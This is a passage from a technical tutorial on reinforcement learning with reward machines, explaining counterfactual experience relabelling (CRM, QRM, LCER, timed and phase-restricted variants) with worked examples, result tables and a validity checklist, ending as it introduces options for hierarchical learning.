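For example, suppose an agent in the coffee task walks through two cells of a corridor into the office. It steps from the far cell to the near cell, then into the office. The agent has no coffee, so the machine is in $u_0$. The learning rate is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and all values start at 0.

On the first step, no event is true and no machine state gives a reward. The values of the near cell are all 0, so nothing changes. On the second step, the label is {office}. The machine ignores the office in $u_0$, so the real experience has a reward of 0 and leaves its entry at 0. In $u_1$ ("has coffee"), the same step is a delivery. The relabelled experience has a reward of 1 and ends the task, so the near cell's value rises to

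$$0 + 0.5\,[\,1 - 0\,] = 0.5$$

The agent then takes the same walk again, still without coffee. The far cell now leads to a cell with a value of 0.5 in $u_1$, so its own value becomes $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$. The near cell's value moves half of the remaining distance to 1, which brings it to 0.75. A third walk continues the pattern:

| After walk | Far cell, no coffee | Near cell, no coffee | Far cell, has coffee | Near cell, has coffee |
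|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

With more walks, the two values for "has coffee" approach 0.9 and 1, the correct returns from those cells. The baseline also produced 0.5 and 0.225 in the earlier example, but it needed two real deliveries, whereas here the agent hasn't found coffee yet. When it finds some and comes back to the far cell, its highest-valued action already leads to the office. A baseline agent would have only zeros to compare, so it would have to choose at random.

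The entries for "no coffee" are still 0, so these walks have not helped the agent find its first coffee, and its search is no better informed than under the baseline. Once the agent has delivered coffee, however, relabelling can also improve the search. Suppose an agent that already has coffee steps onto another coffee station, and the best action from that station has a value of 0.5 in $u_1$. The step changes nothing about the agent's real task, but an agent in $u_0$ would have collected coffee, so the entry for $u_0$ rises from 0 to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$.

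Mistakes carry over between machine states in the same way. In their tabular experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues started every value at 2, which is more than the coffee task can return, so untried actions look attractive. If an agent without coffee then breaks a decoration, CRM lowers the value of that step from 2 to 1 in both machine states. The baseline lowers it only in $u_0$, and the agent would have to break the decoration again while carrying coffee to get the same correction in $u_1$.

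### Why relabelled steps are valid samples

Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that tabular Q-learning with CRM converges to an optimal policy in the limit, as long as the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. Their proof is short because it reuses the standard convergence proof for Q-learning, published by Watkins and Dayan in 1992. That proof needs each update to use a next state drawn with the right probability for the state and action in question. In the cross-product, once the machine has fixed $\bar u'$, this probability is

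$$p'(\langle s',\bar u'\rangle \mid \langle s,\bar u\rangle, a) = p(s' \mid s,a)$$

The machine state doesn't appear on the right-hand side. The environment responds to the agent's action in the same way whatever state the machine is in, so an $s'$ drawn while the machine was in $u_0$ is just as good a sample for $u_1$.

Suppose the floor is slippery, so that a step from the near cell reaches the office with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. An agent without coffee slips on a fifth of its attempts, so a fifth of the relabelled experiences for "has coffee" also contain a slip. The correct value $q$ of taking the step with coffee satisfies $q = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9\,q$, which gives about 0.976. With a suitably decreasing learning rate, the relabelled updates converge to this value even if the agent never carries coffee through the near cell. The argument would fail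 if carrying coffee made the agent slip more often and $s$ didn't record what the agent was carrying. A later section covers cases where relabelling is invalid or useless.

CRM also makes the exploration condition easier to meet. The baseline has to try every action in every pair of environment state and machine state. Under CRM, trying an action once on a square updates that action's entry for all machine states, so the agent only has to keep trying every action on every square, and the machine can be in any state when it does.

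Four relabelled experiences are still less informative than four real steps because they all share the same $s'$. If the agent slips, that one unlucky outcome affects the value estimates for all four machine states. CRM applies what the agent has observed across the whole task but adds no new observations of the environment. The theorem establishes what learning converges to but not how fast, so experiments are needed to measure how much experience CRM saves.

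CRM converges to an optimal policy, unlike methods that solve each stage on its own. When the agent reaches a coffee station, the update for $u_0$ includes the value of being at that station in $u_1$, so the agent can learn to prefer the station that makes the whole errand shortest.

### One value function or one per machine state

QRM, the 2018 forerunner of CRM, gives each machine state its own Q-function $\tilde q_u$ and updates all of them after every real step:

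$$\tilde q_u(s,a) \leftarrow \tilde q_u(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,\delta_r(u)(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde q_{u'}(s',a') - \tilde q_u(s,a)\,\bigr], \qquad u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s'))$$

The Q-functions depend on one another. If a step would move the machine from $u_0$ to $u_1$, the update to $\tilde q_{u_0}$ uses the values in $\tilde q_{u_1}$.

In tabular form, QRM and CRM are the same algorithm. QRM splits CRM's table $\tilde q(s,u,a)$ into one smaller table for each $u$, but each entry gets the same update either way. The convergence proof that Toro Icarte and colleagues published with QRM in 2018 uses much the same argument as the later one, that every QRM update is also a valid Q-learning update in the cross-product.

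QRM could learn several tasks at once from the start. Toro Icarte and colleagues gave the example of an office agent with three reward machines, one for delivering coffee, one for patrolling the squares A to D, and one for delivering both coffee and mail. Under the 2018 definition these have 4, 4 and 5 states, so QRM keeps 13 Q-functions, three of them for states that only mark the end of a task. The agent attempts the tasks in turn, one per episode, and updates all 13 Q-functions at every step. If it crosses the office during a patrol, the experience does little to improve its patrolling but helps it learn to reach the office for both delivery tasks. If there are too many sub-tasks to update at every step, the 2018 paper suggests updating a random subset.

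The two methods begin to differ when neural networks replace the table. QRM trains a separate network for each machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an extra input. Sharing a network helps because much of what the agent learns about moving around is the same in every machine state. But an update for one machine state also changes the network's output for the others, and some of those changes will be harmful. Separate networks avoid this problem, but each has to learn the common part again.

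Toro Icarte and colleagues compared QRM and CRM in the water world, a box of bouncing colored balls that the agent has to touch in certain orders. QRM's networks had 6 hidden layers of 64 units each. To match their performance, CRM needed a network with 3 hidden layers of 1,024 units. Counting only the connections between hidden layers, each small network has about 20,000 weights and the large one has about 2.1 million, roughly a hundred times as many. The networks differed in depth and width as well as in whether machine states shared them, so the comparison can't show which difference made the larger network necessary. The researchers left the trade-off for future work.

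CRM is much simpler to build than deep QRM because it leaves the learning algorithm almost unchanged. Deep QRM has to maintain many networks whose training targets depend on one another. The group had no QRM results for continuous actions because they found it unclear how to combine QRM with the algorithm they used there.

### Adding relabelled steps to a replay buffer

Deep off-policy algorithms already learn from stored experience, so the replay buffer is the natural place for CRM. After each real step, the program stores one experience per machine state. A DQN then trains towards the target

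$$\bar r + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde q_{\theta'}(s',\bar u',a')$$

where $\theta'$ denotes the weights of a slightly older copy of the network, which keeps the targets stable. This is the usual DQN target with a machine state added.

In the water world, Toro Icarte and colleagues trained the baseline after every step on 32 experiences from a buffer of 50,000. For CRM, they multiplied both numbers by the number of machine states, so four states would mean 128 experiences from a buffer of 200,000. If the buffer stayed at 50,000, relabelled copies would fill three quarters of it, and it would cover only the last 12,500 real steps. Without the larger sample, the program would use each stored experience about 8 times on average before discarding it, compared with 32 times for the baseline. The larger samples also require more computation per step, which a later section covers.

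DQN needs one output for each possible action, so it can't handle continuous actions such as the force on a robot's joint. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) adds a second network, the actor, which takes the state as input and outputs an action. The original network, now called the critic, estimates the value of that action. With CRM, both networks receive the machine state, and the target becomes

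$$\bar r + \gamma\, \tilde q_{\theta'}\bigl(s',\bar u',\pi_{\mu'}(s',\bar u')\bigr)$$

where $\pi_{\mu'}$ is an older copy of the actor. For each sampled pair $\langle s,\bar u\rangle$, training also moves the actor's output towards actions that the critic values more highly. A robot heading for one point can therefore improve the way it would move if it were heading for another.

Sun and Lespérance, in *Exploiting Reward Machines with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Domains*, added CRM to soft actor-critic (SAC), a more recent off-policy algorithm. SAC has a random policy and gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied, which encourages exploration. It trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. With CRM, the target is

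$$\bar r + \gamma\,(1-d)\,\Bigl[\min_{i=1,2} \tilde q_i(s',\bar u',\tilde a') - \eta \log \pi(\tilde a' \mid s',\bar u')\Bigr], \qquad \tilde a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s',\bar u')$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the bonus, and $d$ is 1 if the experience ends the task and 0 otherwise. The next action $\tilde a'$ is a fresh sample from the current policy for the relabelled machine state. The target does not depend on the action the agent actually took next, and neither do the targets in DQN and DDPG. All three algorithms can therefore learn from an experience whose machine state the agent was never in.

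An implementation needs to set $d$ separately for each relabelled experience because, as in the tabular algorithm, the same step can end the task in one machine state and not in another. The pseudocode in Sun and Lespérance's paper sets $d$ once, according to whether the environment state is terminal, and copies it to the whole set. An implementation that follows it literally adds the network's output for a terminal machine state to the target. No training experience starts in a terminal machine state, so training never corrects that output. Leaving aside SAC's bonus, if the output were 0.5, the target for delivering coffee would be $1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1.45$ instead of 1. The flag makes no difference in four of the seven tasks in their experiments, because those tasks never end.

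An off-policy algorithm can train on CRM's data and still learn poorly. Sun and Lespérance also tried twin delayed DDPG (TD3), which modifies DDPG to prevent inflated value estimates. SAC with CRM did best on most of their simulated-robot tasks, while TD3 with CRM earned the lowest rewards. TD3 without relabelled experience could learn the easier tasks. Sun and Lespérance suggest that TD3 undervalues the actions that change the machine state, because it takes the lower of two estimates and adds noise to the actions it evaluates. Taking the lower estimate seems unlikely to be the cause, since SAC does it too. The cause may be the noise or the parameter settings, which they kept uniform across the algorithms. They acknowledge that more tuning might improve the results.

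### The difficulty with on-policy methods

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in the key-and-door experiments of the previous section, is on-policy. It collects a batch of behaviour from the current policy, makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely, and then discards the batch. This works only if the behaviour came from the policy that PPO is improving.

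CRM's data violate that condition. Suppose the agent is in a corridor with coffee to the right and the office to the left. Without coffee, its policy goes right with probability 0.9. With coffee, it goes left with probability 0.9. If the agent has no coffee and the program relabels its steps as "has coffee", nine in ten of those steps go right, though the policy for "has coffee" usually goes left. The rewards that follow also come from an agent looking for coffee, so they measure how well the policy for "no coffee" delivers it.

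In principle, a program can correct for this by weighting each step by the ratio of the two probabilities. A step to the left gets a weight of $0.9/0.1 = 9$ and a step to the right gets about 0.11. The weights multiply over successive steps, so ten steps to the left in a row would have a weight of about 3.5 billion, and the agent without coffee would produce them about once in 10 billion attempts. Almost every relabelled walk would have almost no weight, and a very rare one would outweigh all the others. Q-learning avoids the problem because its update takes the action as given and assumes the best action afterwards.

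Sun and Lespérance tried PPO with CRM and reported that it performed very poorly. They concluded that it was unclear how an on-policy method could use counterfactual experience effectively and left the question for future work.

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) make a more developed attempt in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*. Their tasks are formulas in linear temporal logic, including endless tasks such as alternating between two regions. A program translates each formula into an automaton that plays the role of the reward machine. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever the automaton is in an accepting state, and an agent that carries out an endless task correctly visits these states infinitely often. For Q-learning, their method relabels each step for every automaton state, as CRM does. They describe CRM as a special case of their method that handles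 only finite tasks and discrete actions. The restriction to discrete actions is wrong, since Toro Icarte and colleagues had already used CRM with DDPG on a robot with continuous actions.

For policy-gradient methods such as PPO, Voloshin and colleagues relabel whole trajectories. PPO needs the total reward that follows each action, and separately relabelled steps don't join up into a sequence that has one. Their program keeps the recorded environment states and actions, picks a different starting state for the automaton, and runs it through the recorded events. In the notation of reward machines, it does this for every $\bar u_0 \in U$:

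$$\bar u_{t+1} = \delta_u\bigl(\bar u_t,\ L(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\bigr)$$

Only the machine's starting state is a free choice, because the events determine its later states. The walk through the far and near cells gives two trajectories. The one that starts in $u_0$ has no reward. The one that starts in $u_1$ ends with a reward of 1, so its discounted return is 0.9 from the far cell and 1 from the near cell. If the agent finds coffee along the way, both trajectories are in $u_1$ from then on, and the relabelled one adds nothing new.

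Some of their automata also contain jumps, which the agent can make without moving. For the task "eventually stay in the yellow region forever", the agent has to decide when to commit to staying, because leaving the region after the jump means failure. Since a jump doesn't involve the environment, the program can add it to the data without any interaction. The policy-gradient version adds another copy of the trajectory for each moment at which the agent could have jumped.

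Relabelling whole trajectories makes the rewards consistent with the automaton, but the actions still come from the policy for the automaton states that the agent was really in, so the new trajectories are off-policy, as Voloshin and colleagues themselves note. Their theoretical guarantee covers which policies their reward scheme favours, but not whether PPO will find such a policy from this data.

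The experimental evidence is mixed. The experiments tested Q-learning on discrete actions and PPO on continuous ones, each with and without relabelling. Relabelling clearly sped up learning in two gridworlds and in Flatworld, where the agent moves around a plane with colored regions. It did not clearly do so in Carlo, a driving simulator with continuous steering and throttle, where PPO had to learn to drive around a circular track. PPO can therefore sometimes benefit from relabelled trajectories, but relabelling isn't a dependable way round the on-policy restriction. Anyone free to choose the algorithm will have an easier time with an off-policy one.

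### Hindsight replay and counterfactual data augmentation

Other reinforcement learning methods also create extra training data from real experience. The best known is hindsight experience replay (HER), which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017 for agents that take a goal, such as a position to reach, as part of their input. If the agent aims for one position and ends up at another, HER stores the experience a second time with the position it reached as the goal, so a failed attempt also provides a successful example for a different goal.

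Counterfactual data augmentation (CoDA), published by Pitis and colleagues in 2020, creates new environment data by combining two real experiences when parts of the environment don't affect each other. If a robot arm moves on one side of a table while a ball rolls on the other, CoDA can combine the arm's movement from one experience with the ball's movement from another.

| Method | What it changes | What it needs to know |
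|---|---|---|
| CRM | The machine state, and with it the reward | The reward machine and the labelling function |
| HER | The goal, and with it the reward | How to tell whether a state meets a goal |
| CoDA | The environment states, by mixing two experiences | Which parts of the environment are independent at that moment |

On the corridor walk, HER and CRM do nearly the same thing. HER relabels the failed search for coffee as a successful trip to the office, and CRM relabels it as a delivery. They differ when the task involves more than reaching a place. Suppose the agent breaks a decoration on its way to the office. With the office as the goal, HER would count the trip as a success. CRM's experience for "has coffee" ends at the decoration with no reward, because the machine includes the rule against breaking decorations. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that HER's goal states can't encode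 such tasks or ones that loop, such as running back and forth between two points.

HER has the advantage that an agent trained on many goals can often reach a position that was never a goal in training, because nearby positions call for similar actions. In CRM, machine states are just labels with no distance between them, so an agent trained on the bridge machine can't interpret the states of a machine it has never used. When they wrote their 2022 article, Toro Icarte and colleagues had recently developed a method that generalises to new tasks written in temporal logic, but they didn't know how to do the same for reward machines.

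CoDA can produce environment states that the agent has never visited, which neither CRM nor HER can do. But if the ball was touching the arm, the combined experience describes something that could not have happened. CRM avoids this risk because its environment steps are always real. With a correct labelling function, it can go wrong only if the machine state affects what the environment does. CoDA and CRM change different parts of an experience, so a program could in principle create a new step with CoDA and then relabel it for every machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues call combinations with HER and CoDA a promising direction, though they did not test any.

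## Keeping synthetic experience valid in richer tasks

The convergence proof for CRM relies on the fact that the environment's response to an action doesn't depend on the machine state. The same argument works for other kinds of task memory, such as an automaton for endless tasks, a set of clocks or a counter. A relabelled step is still a valid sample if the memory doesn't affect the environment's response and a program can work out how the step would have changed the memory. Several groups have extended relabelling in this way, and each extension requires a new check.

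### Tasks that never end

Voloshin and colleagues call the method described in the previous section LTL-guided counterfactual experience replay (LCER). In one of its tasks, the agent must alternate forever between a yellow and a red region without entering a blue one. The enlarged state is again a pair $\langle s,u\rangle$, but $u$ is now the state of a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which accepts any run that visits an accepting state infinitely often.

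An agent can't prove in finite time that it will carry on forever, so the method gives a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state. With ordinary discounting, this reward can favour the wrong policy. Suppose the agent has two options. The safe one always succeeds and returns to an accepting state every second step. The risky one returns on every step, but it works with probability 0.8 and otherwise fails for good. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are:

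| Option | Chance of doing the task forever | Return with ordinary discounting | Return with eventual discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 5.26 | 10 |
| Risky | 0.8 | 8 | 8 |

Ordinary discounting favours the risky option because its rewards arrive more often. Eventual discounting removes this preference by applying the discount only when the automaton is in an accepting state. The weight on the reward at step $i$ is

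$$\Gamma_i = \prod_{t=0}^{i-1} \gamma(u_t), \qquad \gamma(u) = \begin{cases} \gamma & \text{if } u \text{ is accepting} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The time between visits therefore costs nothing, and the safe option has the higher return.

Voloshin and colleagues proved that the best policy under this scheme has a chance of satisfying the formula that is at most $2m\log(1/\gamma)$ below the highest possible. Here $m$ is the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes on runs that eventually fail. If $m$ is 5, the shortfall is at most about 0.10 with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.01 with $\gamma = 0.999$. The number $m$ is finite if the environment has finitely many states and actions. With infinitely many policies, $m$ can be infinite, which makes the bound useless, because some policies may keep making accepting visits for arbitrarily long before they fail.

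Eventual discounting also adds something to relabel. The discount now depends on the automaton's state, so each relabelled experience needs its own discount as well as its own reward. If the reward arrives on entering an accepting state, the Q-learning target is

$$\bar r + \gamma(\bar u') \max_{a'} \tilde q(s',\bar u',a')$$

where $\bar r$ is 1 if $\bar u'$ is accepting and 0 otherwise. An implementation that copied the discount from the real step would learn the wrong values even though the environment sample was valid.

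As in the example of walking to the office without coffee, relabelling lets the agent learn the last part of the yellow and red loop before it has completed the whole loop.

The experiments covered five tasks in four environments. One environment was a 5 by 8 Pac-Man grid, where a ghost chases the agent with probability 0.8 and otherwise moves at random. Relabelling is valid there because the ghost's behaviour doesn't depend on the automaton's state. The baseline was the same method without relabelling, so the faster learning described earlier is good evidence that LCER itself speeds up learning. The evidence that the agents complete their tasks is weaker. Voloshin and colleagues judged success by looking at the final trajectories because, they note, measuring a policy's chance of satisfying a formula is an open problem outside finite environments.

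Shao's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, addresses two problems with earlier temporal logic methods that have optimality guarantees. It was unclear how to choose the settings on which the guarantees depend, and the methods needed a great deal of experience. Shao combines Q-learning on pairs of environment and automaton states with relabelling, which he calls counterfactual imagining. He reports that the algorithm is provably optimal and more sample efficient than existing methods. He tested it on a probabilistic gate, a frozen lake and an office world.

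### Tasks with deadlines and waiting times

Eventual discounting doesn't reward the agent for finishing sooner, so it doesn't suit a task with a deadline. A reward machine can count time steps only by using a separate state for each one. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks instead. In its timed reward machines, a transition can require a clock to satisfy a condition such as $y \le 14$, and it can reset clocks to zero. The agent chooses an action and how long to wait before taking it. Each action takes one unit of time.

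The enlarged state is $\langle s,u,v\rangle$, where $v$ holds the clock values. In the simpler version of the method, these values are whole numbers. Once a clock passes the largest number in any condition, its exact value no longer matters, so the program records it as "beyond the limit". This keeps the number of enlarged states finite.

For each real step, Roy and colleagues relabel the machine state, the clock values and the waiting time. The waiting time is part of the agent's choice, so here the program changes part of the action as well as the memory. Suppose a taxi must pick up a passenger by time 14, and it does so without waiting when the clock reads 10. The same pick-up provides several other experiences:

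| Assumed clock before | Assumed wait | Clock after the action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 11 | met (the real step) |
| 10 | 3 | 14 | met |
| 12 | 0 | 13 | met |
| 12 | 3 | 16 | missed |

The program adds only waits that satisfy some transition's timing condition, so it would leave out the last row unless the machine had a transition for late pick-ups.

A different wait also changes the reward and the discount. If waiting gives a reward of $-1$ per unit of time and $\gamma = 0.9$, a wait of 3 units gives a total discounted reward of $-(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = -2.71$. The action then takes one more unit, so the value of the next state is multiplied by $0.9^4$, or about 0.66, instead of the 0.9 for an immediate action.

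These samples are valid because Roy and colleagues' model assumes that the next state depends on $s$ and the action but not on the wait, so the environment doesn't change while the agent waits. This assumption is reasonable for a taxi in an otherwise empty grid. It fails for one of their motivating examples, a car that slows down for three seconds to let a pedestrian cross. The pedestrian moves during those three seconds, so driving on immediately can have a very different result from waiting first. Relabelling the wait would be invalid unless a model could predict the pedestrian's movement.

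Clocks also create too many combinations to relabel them all. In one of the taxi tasks, each environment state has 102 combinations of machine state and clock value. With six possible waits, relabelling one step for every combination and wait would produce 612 experiences. Roy and colleagues therefore use only clock values close to the real ones, typically less than 5 away. They then keep the 15 resulting experiences with the highest rewards.

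Keeping only the copies with the highest rewards can bias the data when outcomes are random. Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.8 and then earns 1, and one relabelled copy makes the top 15 only when the action succeeds. The program would discard that copy after every failure, so the action's estimated value in the copy's state would approach 1 instead of 0.8. Roy and colleagues define labels as depending on the state and action, so this can happen only if the reward also depends on where the step ends. Their convergence theorem covers Q-learning on the enlarged states, but not this selection rule. Choosing copies at random, or by how close their clocks are to the real ones, would avoid the problem.

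Roy and colleagues ran experiments in the Taxi environment, which has 500 states, and a Frozen Lake with 64 states, ten holes and a probability of 0.8 that each move succeeds. The taxi had to pick up a passenger, visit a green location and drive to the destination, all within time limits. On the lake, the agent had to reach three goals in order while moving slowly. They ran tabular Q-learning for up to 300,000 steps and averaged the results over ten runs. For this comparison they relabelled only clocks and waits, not the machine state, so the result measures the effect of the new part of the method. Agents with relabelling earned clearly higher returns and finished episodes sooner in both environments.

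The same comparison gave similar results in a second version of the method, where waits can have any length. Exact timing can greatly affect the return. In one small example, a transition rewards the agent only if it waits longer than zero time, and a later one penalises it for taking too long. A wait of 0.1 gives a return of about 11.1, while the comparable policies with whole-number waits give about −3.7 and −4.1. Shorter waits bring the return closer to 11.3, but no wait achieves it, so no optimal policy exists. To get close to the best return with a finite table, the program records which whole numbers the clocks are near and whether they are just above or below them, then relabels these combinations instead of exact clock values.

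### Counters, stacks and running totals

A program can also relabel memory stored as a counter. Suppose an agent may collect any number of parcels and must then deliver exactly that many. The enlarged state is $\langle s,u,c\rangle$, where $c$ is the number of parcels still to deliver. A delivery lowers any count by one, so one real delivery gives a sample for a count of 1, where it completes the task, and another for a count of 7, where six deliveries remain. The program can relabel a stack, which can track nested errands, in the same way if it can compute the new stack from the old one and the events.

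Because these memories have no upper limit, the program can't relabel a step for every possible value. It has to choose a range, such as the counts the agent has reached. The choice should not depend on the outcome of the step, for the same reason as with clocks. The environment's behavior must not depend on the count either. If a heavier load slows the agent down and $s$ doesn't include the load, a delivery with one parcel left is not a valid sample for a delivery with seven.

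Running totals can also express goals such as fairness. Suppose an agent hands out items to two people, and its reward after each item is minus the difference between their totals. Giving an item to the second person changes totals of 3 and 1 to 3 and 2, for a reward of −1. The same action changes totals of 1 and 3 to 1 and 4, for a reward of −3. The agent can therefore learn from one real hand-over as if it had followed many different past allocations. These synthetic experiences stop being valid if people who have already received a lot start refusing items, because the totals then affect whether a hand-over succeeds as well as its reward.

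### Combinations the agent can never reach

A relabelled step can be a correct sample of a situation that never occurs. Suppose the only coffee station is in a one-way doorway, and every episode starts on the near side. An agent on the far side always has coffee. CRM still relabels each step there as if the agent had no coffee, so it trains the agent on a combination of location and reward machine state that it can't reach.

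In a table, these extra updates waste computation but do no harm. The update for a reachable pair uses only the values of pairs that can follow it, which are also reachable, so errors in the unreachable entries can't spread to the entries the agent uses. A neural network, however, shares its weights across all pairs, so training on unreachable pairs can change its output for reachable ones.

In *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic*, Bagatella, Krause and Martius (2024) compared LCER with their own method, which gives the agent extra reward for progress through the automaton. In experiments using soft actor-critic on a simulated robot arm, a four-legged robot and the two-legged HalfCheetah, LCER was less effective than in gridworlds. They suggest that unreachable pairs can harm an agent that interpolates between training samples, as a neural network does.

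This explanation is plausible, but the comparison of returns can't confirm it because the results were noisy and the tasks differed from the gridworld ones in length and difficulty. Relabelling can work well with soft actor-critic, since Sun and Lespérance got their best results on most robot tasks from that combination. Training the same agent with the unreachable pairs removed would test the explanation more directly.

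Their gridworld experiments show a different limit. In one task, the agent must follow a corridor to a goal and avoid a large forbidden area on either side. If it strays, LCER can still use the rest of the episode by relabelling it as if the agent had not yet failed. But until the agent finds the goal, every real and relabelled experience has a reward of 0, so the rewards give it no reason to return to the corridor. Bagatella and colleagues' method gives a negative reward for leaving the corridor, and it learned more efficiently. They still consider LCER a strong method when the agent doesn't have to explore much of the environment to find the goal.

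Timed reward machines may have many more unreachable combinations, because clocks and progress are closely linked. A taxi can't have a passenger on board at time 1 if the nearest passenger is ten moves away. Roy and colleagues counted how many enlarged states their agents visited during training:

| Task | Clock type | Possible enlarged states | States visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, first machine | whole numbers | 51,000 | 1,050 |
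| Taxi, first machine | real time | 1,402,500 | 3,148 |
| Frozen Lake, simplest machine | whole numbers | 768 | 174 |
| Frozen Lake, simplest machine | real time | 2,880 | 247 |

The agents visited about 2% of the possible states in the first row and about 0.2% in the second. Roy and colleagues say this is because no policy can reach most of the remaining states. Some of those states may be reachable but not worth visiting, so the counts don't show exactly how many are unreachable. Still, the agents visited so few states that relabelling every clock value would be wasteful, and it makes sense to stay close to the real clock.

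### When the stage of the task changes the environment

Besides wasting training on unreachable pairs, relabelling can teach the agent something false. When the stage of the task affects how the environment responds, a relabelled step can come from the wrong probability distribution. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) studies environments that change permanently after a certain sequence of events. The agent isn't told the sequence and can't directly see whether the change has happened.

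In the genetic therapy task, an agent moves around a 5 by 5 grid with four gene sites and a medicine cell. The patient's symptom level ranges from 0 to 9, and lower levels earn more reward. In Phase 1, the level rises by 1 with probability 0.75 at each step. Phase 2 begins after the agent has visited sites 1, 2, 1 and 4 in that order, and the level then falls by 1 with probability 0.75 at each step. A five-state automaton tracks the sequence, with four states in Phase 1 and one in Phase 2.

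Relabelling every step for all five states, as CRM does, would mix the two phases. If half of the training data came from each phase, the level would appear to rise with probability 0.375 and fall with probability 0.375 in both phases, so its average change would be zero. The agent would see no benefit in completing the gene sequence, even though doing so cures the patient. More data would not help, because it would be mixed in the same way.

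The solution is to relabel a step only for automaton states in the same phase:

$$\text{relabel for } \bar u \quad \text{only if} \quad \text{phase}(\bar u) = \text{phase}(u)$$

All these states share the same transition probabilities, so the real step is a valid sample for each of them. Corazza and colleagues point out that this set depends only on the current automaton state, so the program fixes it before the environment responds. This prevents the bias that can arise from keeping the highest rewards.

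The agent must also learn the automaton. Their algorithm, TCIRL, uses markers, events that can occur in only one phase. A rise in symptoms proves the patient is still in Phase 1, and a fall without medicine proves Phase 2 has begun. Whenever a marker contradicts the current automaton, a constraint solver finds a new automaton, much as in Krug and Neider's LSRM. Until the automaton is correct, the program may relabel steps for the wrong phase. These errors don't prevent convergence, because the automaton changes only a finite number of times and Q-learning converges from any starting values. In the therapy task, all 50 runs ended with the correct automaton, and none changed it after 80,000 steps.

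A second task has the opposite goal: the agent controls the traffic lights at three intersections and must avoid completing a particular rhythm of light changes. Completing it attracts so many cars that the road stays congested for the rest of the episode. Six of the automaton's seven states belong to the phase before the congestion.

Corazza and colleagues trained TCIRL with and without relabelling for 500,000 steps, using 50 random seeds for each version:

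| Measure | Genetic therapy | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Average automaton states updated per step, first 100,000 steps | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| Gain in average return from relabelling, first 100,000 steps | 4.2 | 14.8 |
| Final return without relabelling | 83.6 | 64.2 |
| Final return with relabelling | 86.2 | 66.6 |

The gain was larger in the traffic task, where agents updated six states on nearly every step. In the therapy task, agents soon learned to trigger the cure and then spent most of their time in Phase 2, which has only one state and so leaves no others to relabel experience for. Agents that knew the correct automaton from the start gained about as much over the first 100,000 steps, 3.4 points in therapy and 16.2 in traffic, so the benefit doesn't depend on learning the automaton at the same time.

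Relabelling also improved performance at the end of training, although it doesn't change which policy is optimal. In the therapy task, agents trained with relabelling had reached Phase 2 by step 10 in 91.7% of test episodes, compared with 52.1% for agents trained without it. Without relabelling, returns in this task had almost stopped rising, so somewhat longer training probably wouldn't have closed the gap. In the traffic task, returns without relabelling were still rising. Even the agents with relabelling fell short of the 68.3 that an optimal traffic policy would score.

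Corazza and colleagues compared relabelling within a phase with no relabelling. The case against relabelling across phases follows from the probabilities, but their experiment doesn't measure how much damage it would do. The two versions they compared also differ in more than the amount of data, because each relabelled update lowers the learning rate for the entry it changes.

A designer can sometimes restore validity by adding the missing information to the environment state. If carrying coffee makes the agent more likely to slip, relabelling is valid for every machine state as long as $s$ records whether the agent is carrying coffee. But a walk without coffee, relabelled for "has coffee", then describes an agent that has completed the coffee stage with empty hands. That combination never occurs, so the relabelled walk doesn't help the agent learn to deliver. The added information prevents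 the sample from doing harm, but relabelling it no longer reduces the experience the agent needs.

### A checklist for a new task

Relabelling is valid if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Does the environment respond to an action in the same way for every memory value used in relabelling? If this holds only within certain groups of values, relabel within those groups.
2. If the program also changes part of the action, such as a waiting time, would the environment have responded in the same way to the changed action?
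3. Can the program compute the new memory, reward, discount and end of the task for each copy? This includes having correct event labels, which a later section covers.
4. Does the program decide which copies to keep without looking at the outcome of the step?
5. Can the learning algorithm use off-policy data?

Valid relabelling is most likely to be useful under these conditions:

1. The agent can reach many of the relabelled combinations. This matters most with a neural network.
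2. Several stages of the task need similar movements, so that experience from one stage helps with another.
3. Ordinary exploration finds the important events, which relabelling can't do for the agent.
4. The number of copies per step is small enough to process, or the program has a sensible way to choose among them.

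## Learning one policy for each step of the task

If a task gives a reward only at the end, CRM has to learn the last stage before it can improve the earlier ones. Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), the second method in Toro Icarte and colleagues' 2022 article, gives each stage its own training reward. The agent learns a separate policy for each transition of the machine, such as one for getting coffee and one for reaching the office, and another policy that chooses among them. This can make learning much faster, but the agent may settle on a worse policy than CRM would find, however long it trains.

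### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced options in 1999 so that an agent could make decisions in larger units than single actions. An option is a triple $\langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta\rangle$:

- $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of states in which the agent may start the option.
- $\pi$ is the policy that chooses actions while the option runs.
- $\beta$ gives the probability that the option ends in each state.

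"Walk to a coffee station" could be an option that can start anywhere and ends when the agent has coffee. An ordinary action also counts as an option, and it always ends after one step.

An agent with suitable options has far fewer decisions to make. A delivery that takes 16 steps requires 16 choices of action but only two of option. Options last for different numbers of steps, so learning to choose among them requires a small change to Q-learning. If an option runs for $k$ steps, the update multiplies the value of the state where it ends by $\gamma^k$ instead of $\gamma$.

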